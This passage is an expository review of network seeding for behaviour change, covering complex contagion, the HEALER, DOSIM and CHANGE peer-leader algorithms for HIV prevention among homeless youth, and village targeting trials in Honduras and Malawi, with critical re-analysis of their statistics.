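The models so far have assumed that one contact is enough to inform someone. In *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, Centola and Macy (2007) argued that many behaviours spread by complex contagion instead, where a person adopts only after contact with at least two different adopters, however often they hear from one. Under simple contagion, if each recommendation from a friend independently has a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. With a threshold of two, that friend alone would never succeed, however many recommendations they made.

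Centola and Macy give four reasons why people might need several sources. An action such as a strike may be worthwhile only if others take part. A surprising claim is more believable when it comes from more than one person. Seeing several friends adopt a fashion or join a protest makes it socially acceptable to do the same. Excitement also builds when people gather. The first three reasons could plausibly apply to a health programme that asks people to do something costly or embarrassing, whereas a message about clinic opening hours needs only one source.

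A threshold of two can prevent adoption from spreading beyond random seeds. In the network of 10,000 people with 10 contacts each, two random seeds have 10 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.01 contacts in common on average. About 99% of the time they share no contacts, so nobody else adopts. Careful placement doesn't help much in that network either, because very few pairs of people have several contacts in common. Placement determines whether adoption spreads in networks where people's contacts know each other, as they often do in real life.

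Suppose instead that the 10,000 people form a ring, and each is in contact with the two nearest people on either side. If people adopt after contact with one adopter and every attempt succeeds, any single seed reaches the whole ring, so choosing the seed carefully makes no difference. If everyone needs contact with two adopters, the distance between seeds matters. When two seeds are next to each other, the next person along knows both and adopts, then the person after that does the same, and the behaviour spreads around the whole ring. When the seeds are more than four places apart, nobody knows two adopters and the behaviour doesn't spread. Only 8 of the 9,999 possible positions for the second seed are close enough, so two random seeds succeed less than once in 1,000 attempts. It takes 42 random seeds to give an even chance that some pair is close enough.

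An algorithm that assumed an independent cascade in which attempts often fail would place its two seeds far apart on this ring, just as it chose Ana and Ella from separate circles. With the seeds that far apart, nobody else would adopt.

Centola and Macy used similar rings to study the links themselves. A single link across the ring can carry a simple message to the far side. If people adopt a behaviour only after two of their contacts have, a threshold of two, it takes three links between the same two neighbourhoods to spread it across. The first two links reach one person, who adopts, and the third reaches that person's neighbour, who then has two contacts who have adopted. For a threshold of a, the number of links is a(a + 1)/2. Random links seldom line up in this way, so the acquaintances who carry news between distant groups may do little to spread such behaviour.

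Akbarpour and colleagues accept that random seeding does badly when everyone has a high threshold, even with a few extra seeds. They expect their result may still hold if enough people need only one contact to take up the behaviour, since those people could spread it between the others.

### Reach against reinforcement

People may not always follow their thresholds as strictly as those on the ring. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) shows that if people occasionally adopt before reaching their threshold, links between distant groups speed up the spread again.

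Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, modelled cases between the independent cascade and the strict threshold. Each exposure to an adopter leads a person to adopt with probability p₁ until that person has met a set number of different adopters, and with a higher probability p₂ from then on. The model becomes the independent cascade when p₁ equals p₂, and the strict threshold when p₁ is 0 and p₂ is 1. Adopters in a network of tight groups share contacts and reinforce each other, while adopters in a random network reach more new people, each of whom hears from only one adopter at first.

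They simulated the spread on rings of close neighbours and on random networks with the same number of contacts per person. Even in the most favourable setting, the rings' lead was at least 5% of the population for only 22% of the combinations of p₁ and p₂. A lead that large also required p₂ to be nearly twice p₁, and they report that empirical studies of peer influence seldom find a ratio that high. As with the range of p in the independent cascade, the share of real behaviours that fall within these combinations may not be 22%.

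These experiments compare networks, and the main ones always start from seeds who know each other, so they do not directly measure what placement is worth. They do suggest when placement should stop mattering. On a random network where everyone has k contacts and adopters remain influential for T rounds, the behaviour can spread without reinforcement once p₁ exceeds

1 − (1 − 1/(k − 1))^(1/T).

With 10 contacts and one round, an adopter wins over more than one other person on average if the chance of adopting after one contact is above 11%. With five rounds, this threshold falls to 2.3%, because each adopter gets several chances to persuade the same people. Above the threshold, a random seed can start a large cascade alone, so a few extra random seeds should again be enough. For a behaviour that people display for months, such as using a new crop, even a small chance of adopting after one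 contact could therefore make careful placement unnecessary.

### Learning how a behaviour spreads before choosing the seeds

To predict which method will do better, a planner would need to know how readily people pass the message on, how long the behaviour has to spread and how many contacts it takes to persuade someone. Small differences in how readily people pass it on are enough to change which method does better. In the network where each person has 10 contacts, a message passed on 8% of the time reaches only a handful of people, while one passed on 20% of the time reaches most of the population. Few programmes could estimate the rate that closely before anyone has passed the message on.

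The number of contacts a person needs before adopting is even harder to observe. Centola and Macy note that total adoption over time often follows an S-shaped curve under both simple and complex contagion, so past adoption figures may not be enough to tell them apart. Akbarpour and colleagues interpret a village trial in Malawi as suggesting that people have adoption thresholds, although the behaviour spread little beyond the seeds.

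Records of individual friendships help only partly in predicting behaviour. In *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks*, Jackson and Storms (2017) fitted two threshold rules to smoking among 1,221 students at an American high school. The better rule, that students smoke if at least 55% of their friends do, misclassified 36% of them. The best rule based on a fixed number of friends, that students smoke if at least two friends do, misclassified 40%, and assuming that everyone smoked misclassified 49%. Smokers may also choose other smokers as friends, which would make either rule fit even if friends did not influence each other.

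The best choice of seeds depends on how a behaviour spreads. If students start smoking only when more than half of their friends smoke, a student with 20 friends needs 11 who smoke, so popular students are among the hardest to persuade. If everyone needs only two friends who smoke, popular students are among the easiest to persuade, and the planner should place the seeds close together. In an independent cascade, where each contact has a separate chance of passing the behaviour on, the planner should spread the seeds out, or save the cost of the survey and pick a few more at random. The network map is the same in every case, so the planner cannot use it to choose between these methods.

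## Choosing peer leaders for HIV prevention among homeless youth

A group led by researchers at the University of Southern California took influence maximisation from simulation to a large trial at drop-in centres for homeless youth in Los Angeles. The group first tested two algorithms, HEALER and DOSIM, in small pilots, then built a third, CHANGE, for the trial. It published results from each stage, so the algorithms' advantage in simulation can be compared fairly directly with their advantage in the field.

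All three algorithms choose "peer leaders", and staff train about four of them at a time over several rounds. The model of spread is a variant of the independent cascade in which an informed person tries to inform each contact once per time step until they succeed. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, a contact has a 67% chance of hearing the message within five steps.

### What HEALER and DOSIM gained in simulation

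*Using Social Networks to Aid Homeless Shelters* (Yadav, Chan and colleagues, 2016) introduced HEALER, a planner that works without certain information about which friendships exist or who has already heard the message. It divides the network into as many parts as there are places in a training session. In each part, it simulates many possible versions of the network and picks the person whose training should lead to the widest spread in the long run. The new leaders then tell staff about their friendships, and HEALER uses this information to plan the next session.

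On two networks of roughly 150 to 170 homeless youth, HEALER reached about 70% more people than an earlier planner called PSINET. When the programme trained 40 people over ten rounds, HEALER reached about 110% more than a version of the greedy algorithm. These figures leave out the trained leaders, which makes the percentages larger. For example, if 40 leaders reach 105 other people instead of 50, the number reached rises by 110%, but the total informed rises by only 61%, from 90 to 145. On two smaller networks, HEALER had no significant lead because it was already reaching nearly everyone. Neither baseline was the centres' usual practice of training the most popular youth.

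HEALER requires the probability that one friend will pass the message to another, but nobody knows that probability. *Uncharted but not Uninfluenced* (Wilder, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) presents DOSIM, which works with a range of values instead. It uses robust optimisation to find a plan that does well wherever in that range the true value lies.

DOSIM treats the problem as a game between a planner, who picks the leaders, and an opponent, who picks the probabilities under which those leaders do worst compared with the best choice for the same probabilities. The game has too many possible moves to list, so the algorithm starts with a few for each side, solves that small game, adds each side's best reply to the other, and repeats until neither side has a better reply.

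In simulation, DOSIM's worst result was about 90% of what the greedy algorithm achieved when given the true probabilities. A version that assumed fixed probabilities and perfect attendance fell to about 72%. DOSIM's figure dropped to 84% when its planning range was half as wide as the range of possible true values, so its robustness depends on planning for a wide enough range. When DOSIM and HEALER were both given the probabilities, DOSIM did between 4% worse and 25% better than HEALER, and both did much better than training the most connected youth.

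### Three pilots with 173 young people

The group tested HEALER, DOSIM and the most-connected rule in three pilots at two centres over seven months, starting in spring 2016. Each pilot recruited a different group of youth. One month after the training, staff asked participants whether anyone in the study had talked to them about preventing HIV. Yadav, Wilder and colleagues report the following results in *Influence Maximization in the Field*.

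| | HEALER | DOSIM | Most connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth recruited | 62 | 56 | 55 |
| Share trained as leaders | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| Share surveyed at one month | 73% | 73% | 65% |
| Share of non-leaders who had heard the message | about 70% | about 70% | about 27% |
| Share of friendships that joined two leaders | 8% | 4% | 21% |

*Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice in Influence Maximization*, a later summary by Yadav, Wilder and colleagues, reports that the two algorithms informed about 160% more of the non-leaders than the most-connected rule did. The earlier paper puts the gain at 184%, but an increase from 27% to 70% is only about 160%.

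A plausible explanation for the difference is that many of the most connected youth in the pilots were friends with each other, so their conversations reached people who already knew the message. They also came from only some of the network's four main groups in each round, while HEALER picked someone from all four each time. The same overlap made Ana and Ben a poor pair of seeds in the cascade model.

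HEALER and DOSIM beat the most-connected rule by more in the field than in simulation. When Yadav and colleagues simulated all three methods on the network from the pilot that used the most-connected rule, HEALER informed about 53% more non-leaders than that rule, and DOSIM about 76% more. The field advantage was 160%, so the sim-to-field gap (simulated advantage minus field advantage) was about −107 percentage points for HEALER and −84 for DOSIM. These estimates are rough because the simulations used one network and the field results came from three.

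However, each method was tested on only one network, so differences between the pilots could come from the method, the centre, the season or the particular group of young people. The researchers tried to rule out other explanations by simulating the spread from the leaders who had taken part. The simulations came within about 10% of the field results for HEALER and the most-connected rule. For DOSIM, they predicted that about 40% of non-leaders would hear the message, but about 70% did. Something outside the model therefore seems to have added about 30 percentage points in that pilot. A similar influence in another pilot could account for much of the 43-point lead over the most-connected rule.

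The paper also reports extremely small p-values for differences between simulated results. These p-values show that the researchers ran the simulation enough times to measure its average precisely, and more runs would make them even smaller. They are not evidence that the model describes the young people correctly.

The HIV testing results rest on very few people. Among non-leaders who had heard the message and had no recent test when they joined, 37% in the HEALER pilot and 25% in the DOSIM pilot then took one, and nobody in the most-connected pilot did. But only about 36 people in the most-connected pilot returned for the survey, and some of them were leaders. Roughly seven or eight non-leaders had heard the message. If about 40% of these had no recent test, as in the HEALER pilot, the zero is based on about three people. Even if each had a 37% chance of taking a test, there would be a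 one in four chance that none did.

Rice, Petering and colleagues (2016), in *Pilot Testing an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm That Selects Homeless Youth Peer Leaders*, followed the HEALER group for three months. Among the 38 people who answered every survey, the share with a recent HIV test rose from 58% to 82% after one month and was 76% after three. The leaders had mainly promoted testing, and the share who reported unprotected sex hardly changed, at 64%, 66% and 66%. This analysis had no comparison group, and repeated questions about testing might have encouraged some people to get tested.

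### Facebook friends and absent leaders

HEALER's designers had hoped to avoid interviewing everyone about their friendships, which took months and cost thousands of dollars. They built a Facebook application that recorded which participants were friends online. They expected it to miss some real friendships and planned to use statistical methods to fill in likely missing links.

The pilot showed that Facebook links were a poor record of who talked to whom. Some Facebook friends were no longer in touch, and some people who spent time together had no link online. Nine of the young people staff approached declined to join, mostly because they did not want to share their Facebook information. The researchers added friendships they had observed at the centre and assumed a 1% chance that any remaining pair were friends.

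Attendance was a larger problem. HEALER selected 24 leaders over three rounds, but staff could contact only 16 of them and only 11 took part, so more than half of the computed plan was not carried out. Only one person refused. Most of the others had become hard to find, as homeless youth may be in jail, staying with relatives or without money for the bus.

The pilots handled absences differently. HEALER marked missing people as unavailable and planned again, while DOSIM gave staff a list of substitutes for each leader. In the most-connected pilot, staff invited the next most connected person. The pilots therefore tested each algorithm together with its way of replacing people.

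### How CHANGE chooses leaders

Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues designed CHANGE, the three-step method in *End-to-End Influence Maximization in the Field*, so that a centre could run the whole process itself. DOSIM needed hours on a high-performance computing system, while CHANGE runs in minutes on a laptop.

**CHANGE asks about a fifth of the youth who their friends are.** In a pilot with 64 young people, staff interviewed 12. They picked six of them at random, then interviewed one randomly chosen friend of each. Friends tend to be better connected than the people who name them, because someone with six friends can appear on six people's lists. In this network, people had 2.98 friends on average, while a randomly chosen friend had 4.04. The interviews therefore found more friendships than 12 random interviews would have. CHANGE could also choose leaders whom the 12 had named but staff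 had not interviewed.

To check whether young people's own accounts of their friendships were good enough, the researchers recorded friendships among another group of 72 in three ways. The young people named 51 friendships, field workers observed 23 and centre staff reported 46. The young people had named only about 2 of the field workers' 23 and 6 of the staff's 46. In simulation, leaders chosen using the self-reported friendships still achieved at least 87% of the best spread, even when the researchers treated every friendship recorded only by field workers or staff as real. Inaccurate friendship data can apparently be good enough for choosing leaders, at least if the cascade model is right.

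**CHANGE chooses leaders who should do well whatever the chance of passing on the message.** The pilot version did this indirectly, by making a plan for each of ten possible values of the transmission probability p, testing every plan under every value, and keeping the one with the best worst-case result. The table shows part of the test on one network of about 150 homeless youth. Each entry is the spread as a percentage of the spread CHANGE's planner achieved when given the true p.

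| Value of p used for planning | True p = 0.01 | True p = 0.2 | True p = 0.5 | True p = 0.8 | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 81.0% | 83.4% | 88.1% | 81.0% |
| 0.2 | 88.7% | 100% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 88.7% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 95.7% | 100% | 98.8% | 85.5% |
| 0.8 | 84.9% | 93.1% | 97.8% | 100% | 84.9% |

CHANGE plans for p = 0.2 in this case. The best leaders are close together at the centre of the network if p is very low, but if p is high, a few leaders can inform the centre and the others are more useful at the edges. Planning for 0.2 covers the centre well and still leaves some leaders for elsewhere. All the entries are above 80%, which suggests a wrong guess at p would have done little harm here.

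For the trial, the researchers replaced this step with a direct search for the set of leaders S that would

maximise, over S, the minimum over p of f(S, p) / OPT(p),

where f(S, p) is the expected number of people informed and OPT(p) is the most that any set could achieve with the same p. Without the division, the worst case would always be the lowest p, because the message then spreads least whoever starts it. Suppose the best possible sets inform 20 people when p is low and 80 when it is high. A set of central leaders informs 20 and 56, or 100% and 70% of the best. A more scattered set informs 17 and 72, or 85% and 90%. The rule chooses the scattered set, because its worst percentage is higher.

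This protects the programme against a wrong value of p, but not against the wrong kind of model, such as a cascade model used when people act only after hearing from two friends.

**CHANGE chooses each training group after seeing who attended the previous session.** It uses a greedy algorithm that accounts for who has already been trained and the chance that each person invited will stay away. If nobody from one part of the network attends the first session, CHANGE can invite other people from that part to the second. Wilder and colleagues proved that this procedure achieves at least (e − 1)/(2e − 1), or about 39%, of the spread of the best plan that adapts to attendance. The proof assumes that the network and p are correct.

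### A sampling method with a stronger guarantee

CHANGE has no mathematical guarantee for its first step, choosing whom to interview. *Maximizing Influence in an Unknown Social Network* (Wilder, 2018) describes an earlier method from the same group, ARISEN, that does. ARISEN assumes that the network consists of close-knit communities with few links between them, and it is designed to place one leader in each of the largest. An interviewer starts with a random person, moves to a random friend of that person, then to a random friend of that friend, and so on. This walk usually stays inside one community, so it can be used to estimate that community's size. ARISEN repeats this from many starting points, then gives less weight to starting points in large communities because random selection lands in them more often.

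The difficulty was finding the next person in the chain. In the group's feasibility study, staff located only 53% of the friends whom young people named. If a five-step walk needed a particular friend at each step, and each friend had an independent 53% chance of being at the centre, staff would complete the walk about 4% of the time. CHANGE needs just one friend of each randomly chosen person, and staff found at least one for 80% or more of those who had named anyone.

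The researchers probably lost little by dropping the guarantee. Wilder (2018) states in *Thesis Proposal* that ARISEN needs a number of interviews at most proportional to (log n)⁶ for a network of n people. This grows slowly for very large networks, but (log n)⁶ is already about 9,500 when n = 100. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee that ARISEN would work with fewer than 100 interviews at a centre with 100 clients, although in simulations ARISEN often did well after interviewing 15% to 20% of a network.

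When Wilder and colleagues simulated CHANGE on three real networks of homeless youth, it achieved 70%, 72% and 88% of the spread that its planner achieved with the complete network. In the field pilot, 80% of the non-leaders who answered the follow-up survey had heard the message, compared with about 70% in the HEALER and DOSIM pilots. Only 34 of the 64 participants provided follow-up data, and the group does not claim that CHANGE was better than the earlier algorithms. They did not run another pilot of the most-connected rule alongside the CHANGE pilot.

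### The trial with 713 young people

The trial enrolled 713 young people at three drop-in centres, in nine deployments divided between three arms. The researchers trained leaders chosen by CHANGE in one arm and the most connected youth in another. In the third, they carried out surveys without training anyone. *A Longitudinal Exploration of How Connections to Staff Facilitate Efficacy*, which uses data from the same project, dates the recruitment to 2017–2019 and gives a slightly higher total of 731.

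*Clinical Trial of an AI-Augmented Intervention for HIV Prevention in Youth* (Wilder, Onasch-Vera and colleagues, 2021) reports statistically significant reductions in risky behaviour in the CHANGE arm but not in the other two arms. The researchers describe the trial as the first they know of to empirically validate AI methods for optimising health interventions in social networks.

The odds ratio of 0.69 mentioned earlier (interval 0.49 to 0.98) compares condomless anal sex in the CHANGE group with the observation-only group. The same comparison for the most-connected rule gave an odds ratio of 0.80 (interval 0.55 to 1.17). Only the interval for CHANGE excludes 1, but that could happen even if the two methods had very similar effects, so these results do not show that CHANGE was better than the most-connected rule, which is the usual practice.

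The published intervals allow a rough direct comparison. Analysts normally calculate intervals for odds ratios on a log scale, where a 95% interval is 3.92 standard errors wide.

- For CHANGE, the standard error is ln(0.98/0.49)/3.92, or about 0.177.
- For the most-connected rule, it is ln(1.17/0.55)/3.92, or about 0.193.
- The difference between the two effects is ln 0.69 − ln 0.80, or about −0.148. If the estimates are independent, its standard error is √(0.177² + 0.193²), or about 0.261.

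The odds ratio for CHANGE against the usual practice of choosing the most-connected youth is about 0.86 when converted back from logarithms, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.44. The data are therefore compatible with anything from CHANGE almost halving the odds of condomless anal sex to raising them by 44%.

The estimates are not independent, because both use the same observation-only group. If that group happened to report unusually risky behaviour, both programmes would look better than they were. With arms of similar size, the correlation between the estimates should be about 0.5, which narrows the interval to 0.60–1.24. The interval would exclude 1 only if the correlation exceeded about 0.9.

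| Comparison | Odds ratio for condomless anal sex | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| CHANGE against observation only | 0.69 | 0.49 to 0.98 |
| Most connected against observation only | 0.80 | 0.55 to 1.17 |
| CHANGE against most connected, if the estimates are independent | 0.86 | 0.52 to 1.44 |
| CHANGE against most connected, if their correlation is 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.60 to 1.24 |

The best estimate is that CHANGE's way of choosing leaders was better than the old one, but the trial did not establish whether it was much better, slightly better or worse.

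### Assignment, missing answers and self-reports

The design weakens even the comparison with observation only. The researchers assigned whole deployments to the arms and did not randomise individuals. Each arm had only three deployments on average, so one unusual group, or a change in local services during one deployment, could noticeably alter an arm's result. With so few groups, the intervals may also be too narrow, unless the analysis fully allowed for similarities between people in the same deployment.

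Rice, Wilder and colleagues (2021) call the trial's design quasi-experimental in their medical journal report, *A Peer-Led, Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Social Network Intervention to Prevent HIV*. In their count, 472 people completed the follow-up survey after one month and 415 after three, so about a third of participants missed the first follow-up and more than two-fifths missed the second.

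Losses on this scale can create an apparent effect if they are related to the behaviour being measured. Suppose 30% of the young people in each of two arms have unprotected sex and neither programme changes this. In one arm, 58% return for the survey regardless of their behaviour. In the other, 50% of those who have unprotected sex return, and 62% of the rest do. About 58% of the second arm also return overall, but the odds ratio among those who return is 0.50/0.62, or about 0.81. That is close to the published figure for the most-connected rule, and comparing overall return rates between the arms would not reveal the problem.

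The outcomes were also self-reported by the young people. Someone who has spent weeks hearing that condoms are important may be less willing to admit to not using one, which could make both programmes look better than observation only. This bias should affect the comparison between CHANGE and the most-connected rule less, because both arms heard the same kind of message.

### What the later analyses found

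The journal report gives stronger statistical evidence on condomless anal sex than the intervals above. It found that the change over time differed between the CHANGE arm and the analysis's reference group, with a p-value below 0.001. The earlier interval for CHANGE corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, so the two reports must have analysed the data differently. A result this sensitive to the choice of analysis deserves some caution. If the reference group was the observation-only arm, the smaller p-value is also no better evidence that CHANGE beat the most-connected rule.

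Rice and colleagues also found a significant increase in HIV knowledge, the second outcome, among the peer leaders in both arms. This shows that the leaders learned from their training, but not that either way of choosing them spread the knowledge further. In the journal article, they conclude that peer-leader programmes in general are effective for this population, rather than that the algorithm is superior.

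A later analysis of the same trial measured an outcome closer to what CHANGE was meant to improve. In *Effects of a Three-Group Social Network Intervention on Sexual Health Conversations*, DiGuiseppi, Davis and colleagues (2023) used surveys over three months to estimate how many people each participant talked to about HIV, testing, condoms and preventive medication. On their scale, these conversations increased by 0.22 in the CHANGE arm and by 0.40 in the most-connected arm, and did not increase in the observation-only arm. The difference between the two programmes was not significant, but it was in the opposite direction from what the simulations and the first pilots would suggest.

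This measure differs slightly from the algorithm's objective. Popular leaders could have more conversations than CHANGE's leaders and still inform fewer people if they mostly talked to friends who had already heard the message. The pilots used a more relevant measure, which was whether each person had heard the message from someone in the study.

DiGuiseppi and colleagues also tested whether the additional conversations could explain the other outcomes. The conversations accounted for a small part of the improvement in HIV knowledge in both arms, but did not significantly explain the change in condomless sex. If CHANGE reduced risky behaviour by spreading conversations more widely, the analysis should show some sign of it. The analysis may have missed a real link, or the content of the conversations may have mattered more than their number. The reduction in condomless sex in the CHANGE arm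 may also have had little to do with how the algorithm chose peer leaders.

Network theory predicts that, when people talk readily, a few more leaders picked at random would do about as well as a carefully planned set. The group never tested this prediction, because none of the pilots or trial arms used randomly chosen leaders.

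## Village trials of network targeting in Honduras, Malawi and India

Unlike the Los Angeles trial, two trials in Honduras compared network targeting with randomly chosen seeds. They randomly assigned whole villages, which were isolated enough that people in different arms had little contact. In Malawi, researchers simulated how a farming technique would spread through 200 villages, trained the farmers selected using the simulations, and tracked adoption for three years.

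### Vitamins and chlorine in 32 Honduran villages

*Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change* (Kim, Hwong and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial in villages with 5,773 participants. The researchers introduced two products, multivitamins and chlorine for purifying drinking water, through seeds who made up 5% of each village. For each product, they randomly assigned nine villages to each of three ways of choosing seeds: picking people at random, picking the people whom other villagers named most often as a contact, and friend nomination, which picks random people and then seeds a random friend of each.

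Friend nomination needs no map of the network. Like CHANGE's interviews, it relies on friends being better connected, on average, than the people who name them. Lee and Jo (2026), in *Friendship paradoxes in networks*, give the average number of contacts of the person at the end of a randomly chosen friendship as

mean + variance / mean,

where the mean and variance describe the number of contacts across the whole network. The average for a random friend of a random person is slightly different, because it also depends on who is friends with whom. In the seven-person network that includes Ana and Ben, people have 2 contacts on average, and a random friend of a random person has 2.24. If everyone had the same number of contacts, the method would gain nothing. In the Honduran villages, people named the nominated friends as contacts 1.4 times as often as the random seeds, and the most connected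 seeds 2.2 times as often.

Each seed received the product, instructions and four tickets to give to people in other households. A villager could exchange a ticket at a local shop for the same product, and the first people to do so received four more tickets to pass on. The main outcome was the share of available tickets that villagers redeemed.

| Seeds | Vitamin tickets redeemed | Chlorine tickets redeemed |
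|---|---|---|
| Nominated friends | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| Random villagers | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| Most connected villagers | 61.0% | 55.9% |

For vitamins, nominated friends beat random seeds by 8.1 percentage points, and the most connected seeds did worse than random ones. For chlorine, the trial detected no difference.

The relative gain for vitamins was 12.2%, with an interval from 6.9% to 17.9%. This interval treats each ticket as independent, although the researchers assigned whole villages to each arm. Its width implies roughly 1,400 tickets per arm, or 150 per village. Under the standard correction for grouped data, a correlation of about 0.03 between tickets from the same village would widen the interval enough to include zero.

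Kim and colleagues also fitted a multilevel model that controlled for differences between people and villages, and found that villagers redeemed tickets from nominated friends at 1.65 times the rate of tickets from random seeds (interval 1.10 to 2.47). For the second wave of tickets, the ratio was 1.15 and not statistically significant. The trial therefore provides reasonable evidence that nominated friends influenced their own contacts, but little evidence that they started longer cascades.

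A seed with 20 contacts also had only four tickets, the same number as a seed with five contacts, so the trial measured how readily people accepted an offer more than how many people a seed could reach.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the two products spread differently. Villagers already thought vitamins were beneficial, so one recommendation might be enough. Purifying water takes several steps and uses a product that villagers knew mainly from washing clothes, so people might need to hear about it from several contacts. This is plausible, but the products also differed in price and availability, and comparing only two products cannot show which of these differences mattered.

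Earlier simulations gave conflicting results on whether the most connected people make good seeds. The researchers did not publish a simulated advantage for these villages, so the advantages measured in the trial cannot be compared with simulated ones.

### Seeds chosen by simulation in Malawi

In *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021) tested seed farmers that a simulation had chosen. They worked with Malawi's agriculture ministry, whose extension workers often cover 30 to 50 villages each. These workers train a few farmers and rely on them to teach the others.

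The technique was pit planting, which means sowing maize in shallow pits that hold water. Almost nobody in the villages used it at the start, and it raised yields by about 44% among the trained farmers who adopted it. Extension workers trained two farmers in every village, and the researchers randomly assigned 50 villages to each way of choosing them:

- **Extension workers' choice.** The workers picked two farmers as they normally would. According to Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2016), in *Making networks work for policy*, this typically involved asking village leaders for names. It could draw on knowledge of who was keen, persuasive or trusted, which a network map does not contain.
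- **Two central seeds.** The simulation assumed complex contagion, in which most farmers need about two informed contacts. It usually picked two well-connected farmers with contacts in common.
- **One central and one outlying seed.** The simulation assumed that one informed contact is usually enough, so it placed the second seed in a different part of the network.
- **Seeds chosen by location.** The simulation again assumed complex contagion, but replaced the network map with a guess that farmers know each other if their plots are within about 80 metres.

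To build the map, the researchers asked more than 80% of households in every village whom they consulted about farming. They simulated every possible pair of seeds 2,000 times and picked the pair that informed the most people on average. With so many runs, chance errors in the simulation should have been small and added little to the optimiser's curse. Errors in the map or in the rule of spread would remain.

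Extension workers also carried out the plan almost in full, training 93% of the selected farmers or their spouses. In HEALER's pilot, by contrast, fewer than half of the chosen leaders took part.

After three years, about 11% of surveyed farmers in the villages with two central seeds had adopted pit planting, compared with 7.5% in the villages where extension workers chose the seeds. The difference was 3.6 percentage points in both the second and third years. The confidence intervals, calculated from the standard errors, are 0.5 to 6.7 points for the second year and −1.5 to 8.7 for the third, so only the second-year difference is statistically significant. The third-year results cover 141 villages instead of 200 because training started a year late in one district.

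The difference was clearer in whether the technique spread at all. After three years, the survey found no adopters other than the seeds in about 45% of the extension workers' villages, compared with 15% of villages with two central seeds. Some of these villages may have had a few adopters whom the survey missed, because it covered only about 24 randomly chosen households in each. If 3% of households in a large village had adopted the technique, a sample of that size would miss all of them almost half the time.

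The trial is less informative about which model of spread to use. The survey found at least one adopter besides the seeds in 85% of villages with two central seeds, 73% of those with one central and one outlying seed, and 73% of those with seeds chosen by location. Neither 73% result was significantly different from the 85%. The arms also overlapped, because in half the villages at least one farmer was the best choice under more than one model.

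### What the simulations predicted for Malawi

Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues also report the simulations' predictions in an earlier version of the article, *Can Network Theory-based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (2020). The table compares these predictions with the survey results after three years. The predictions account for the survey covering only a sample of each village.

| Outcome and seeds | Predicted if most farmers need two contacts | Predicted if most need one | Observed |
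|---|---|---|---|
| **Villages with an adopter besides the seeds** | | | |
| Extension workers' choice | 54% | 93% | 54% |
| Two central seeds | 82% | 94% | 85% |
| One central, one outlying | 43% | 96% | 73% |
| Chosen by location | 49% | 86% | 73% |
| **Farmers adopting, apart from the seeds** | | | |
| Extension workers' choice | 13.8% | 50.4% | 7.5% |
| Two central seeds | 30.0% | 57.6% | 11.1% |
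| One central, one outlying | 11.6% | 59.4% | 8.1% |
| Chosen by location | 10.6% | 39.1% | 8.8% |

The model in which most farmers need one contact greatly overestimated spread. The model in which most need two closely predicted the share of villages with any adopter, both for the central seeds and for the extension workers' choice. On this outcome, the advantage of central seeds was 27.5 percentage points in simulation and 30.4 in the field, a sim-to-field gap of about −3 points. But it also predicted that the other two arms would do worse than the extension workers' choice, and both did better.

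The gap between simulation and field is much larger for the share of farmers who adopted. In the second year, two central seed farmers led the extension workers' choice by 4.7 percentage points in simulation and 3.6 in the field. By the third year, the simulated lead had grown to 16.2 points while the field lead was still 3.6, a gap of 12.6 points.

This gap arises partly because the simulation counts farmers who become informed, while the trial counts those who adopt. Only about 30% of the trained seeds adopted pit planting in the first year. If informed villagers adopted at the same rate, the predicted lead in the third year would be about 4.9 points, and the gap would be only 1.3 points. In the second year, the predicted lead would be 1.4 points, below the lead seen in the trial.

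Using a ratio avoids guessing this rate, because any constant rate cancels out. In the third year, the model predicted 2.2 times as many adopters with central seeds as with seeds chosen by extension workers. The observed ratio was about 1.5, with uncertainty extending to almost 2.2. The simulation probably overestimated how much central seeds would increase adoption, but the trial was not precise enough to show by how much.

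The close match on villages with any adopter deserves similar caution. If two of the surveyed farmers in a village are informed and each has a 30% chance of adopting, the survey will find an adopter only 51% of the time, whereas the simulation would always count that village as a success.

### Whether Malawian farmers needed two contacts

Beaman and colleagues looked for more direct evidence of complex contagion by comparing farmers in similar network positions who, by chance, knew different numbers of trained seeds. In the first year, knowing two seeds raised the chance of having heard of pit planting by 8.4 percentage points, while knowing one raised it by 0.2 points. If each seed had a separate chance of passing on the news, two seeds should have had at most about twice the effect of one.

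The evidence on adoption is weaker. In the second year, farmers who knew two seeds were 3.9 percentage points more likely to adopt than those who knew none, and farmers who knew one were 1.2 points more likely. The difference between knowing two seeds and knowing one was not significant, and the figures could plausibly arise if each seed independently gave a farmer some chance of adopting. By the third year, neither group was detectably more likely to adopt than farmers who knew no seeds, perhaps because the information had reached those farmers too.

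Beaman and colleagues also considered whether farmers talked too little for seeds chosen without a network map to succeed. About 18% of farmers reported discussing pit planting with a given trained seed each year. The researchers calculate that, even on a conservative estimate, the training caused enough conversations for random seeds to start a large cascade if one contact were sufficient. They conclude that complex contagion is a likely explanation for the failures, but acknowledge that central seeds could have done better for other reasons.

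A mixture of farmers, some needing one informed contact and others needing two, would fit the results better than either simulation. With such a mixture, seeds placed far apart can start some adoption, as they did in the field, while central seeds still have an advantage. Beaman and colleagues suggested this explanation after seeing the results and did not use it to choose seeds in new villages.

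### Finding central people without a full map

Mapping 200 villages to choose 400 farmers is too expensive for routine use, so one arm of the trial used location instead. Location poorly predicted who talks to whom. The two farmers chosen this way had about 9 and 6 contacts on average, compared with 17 and 13 for the two central seeds. They also tended to be poorer, because many households live on their own plots, and those with many close neighbours have less land.

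Beaman and colleagues simulated cheaper methods on the maps they already had, again assuming that most farmers need two informed contacts. Training two random farmers produced 57% of the adoption achieved by training the best pair. Interviewing two random farmers and training two friends of the better connected one produced 73%. Also asking that farmer's friends about their own contacts, and training the two best connected, raised the figure to 84% with about eight interviews.

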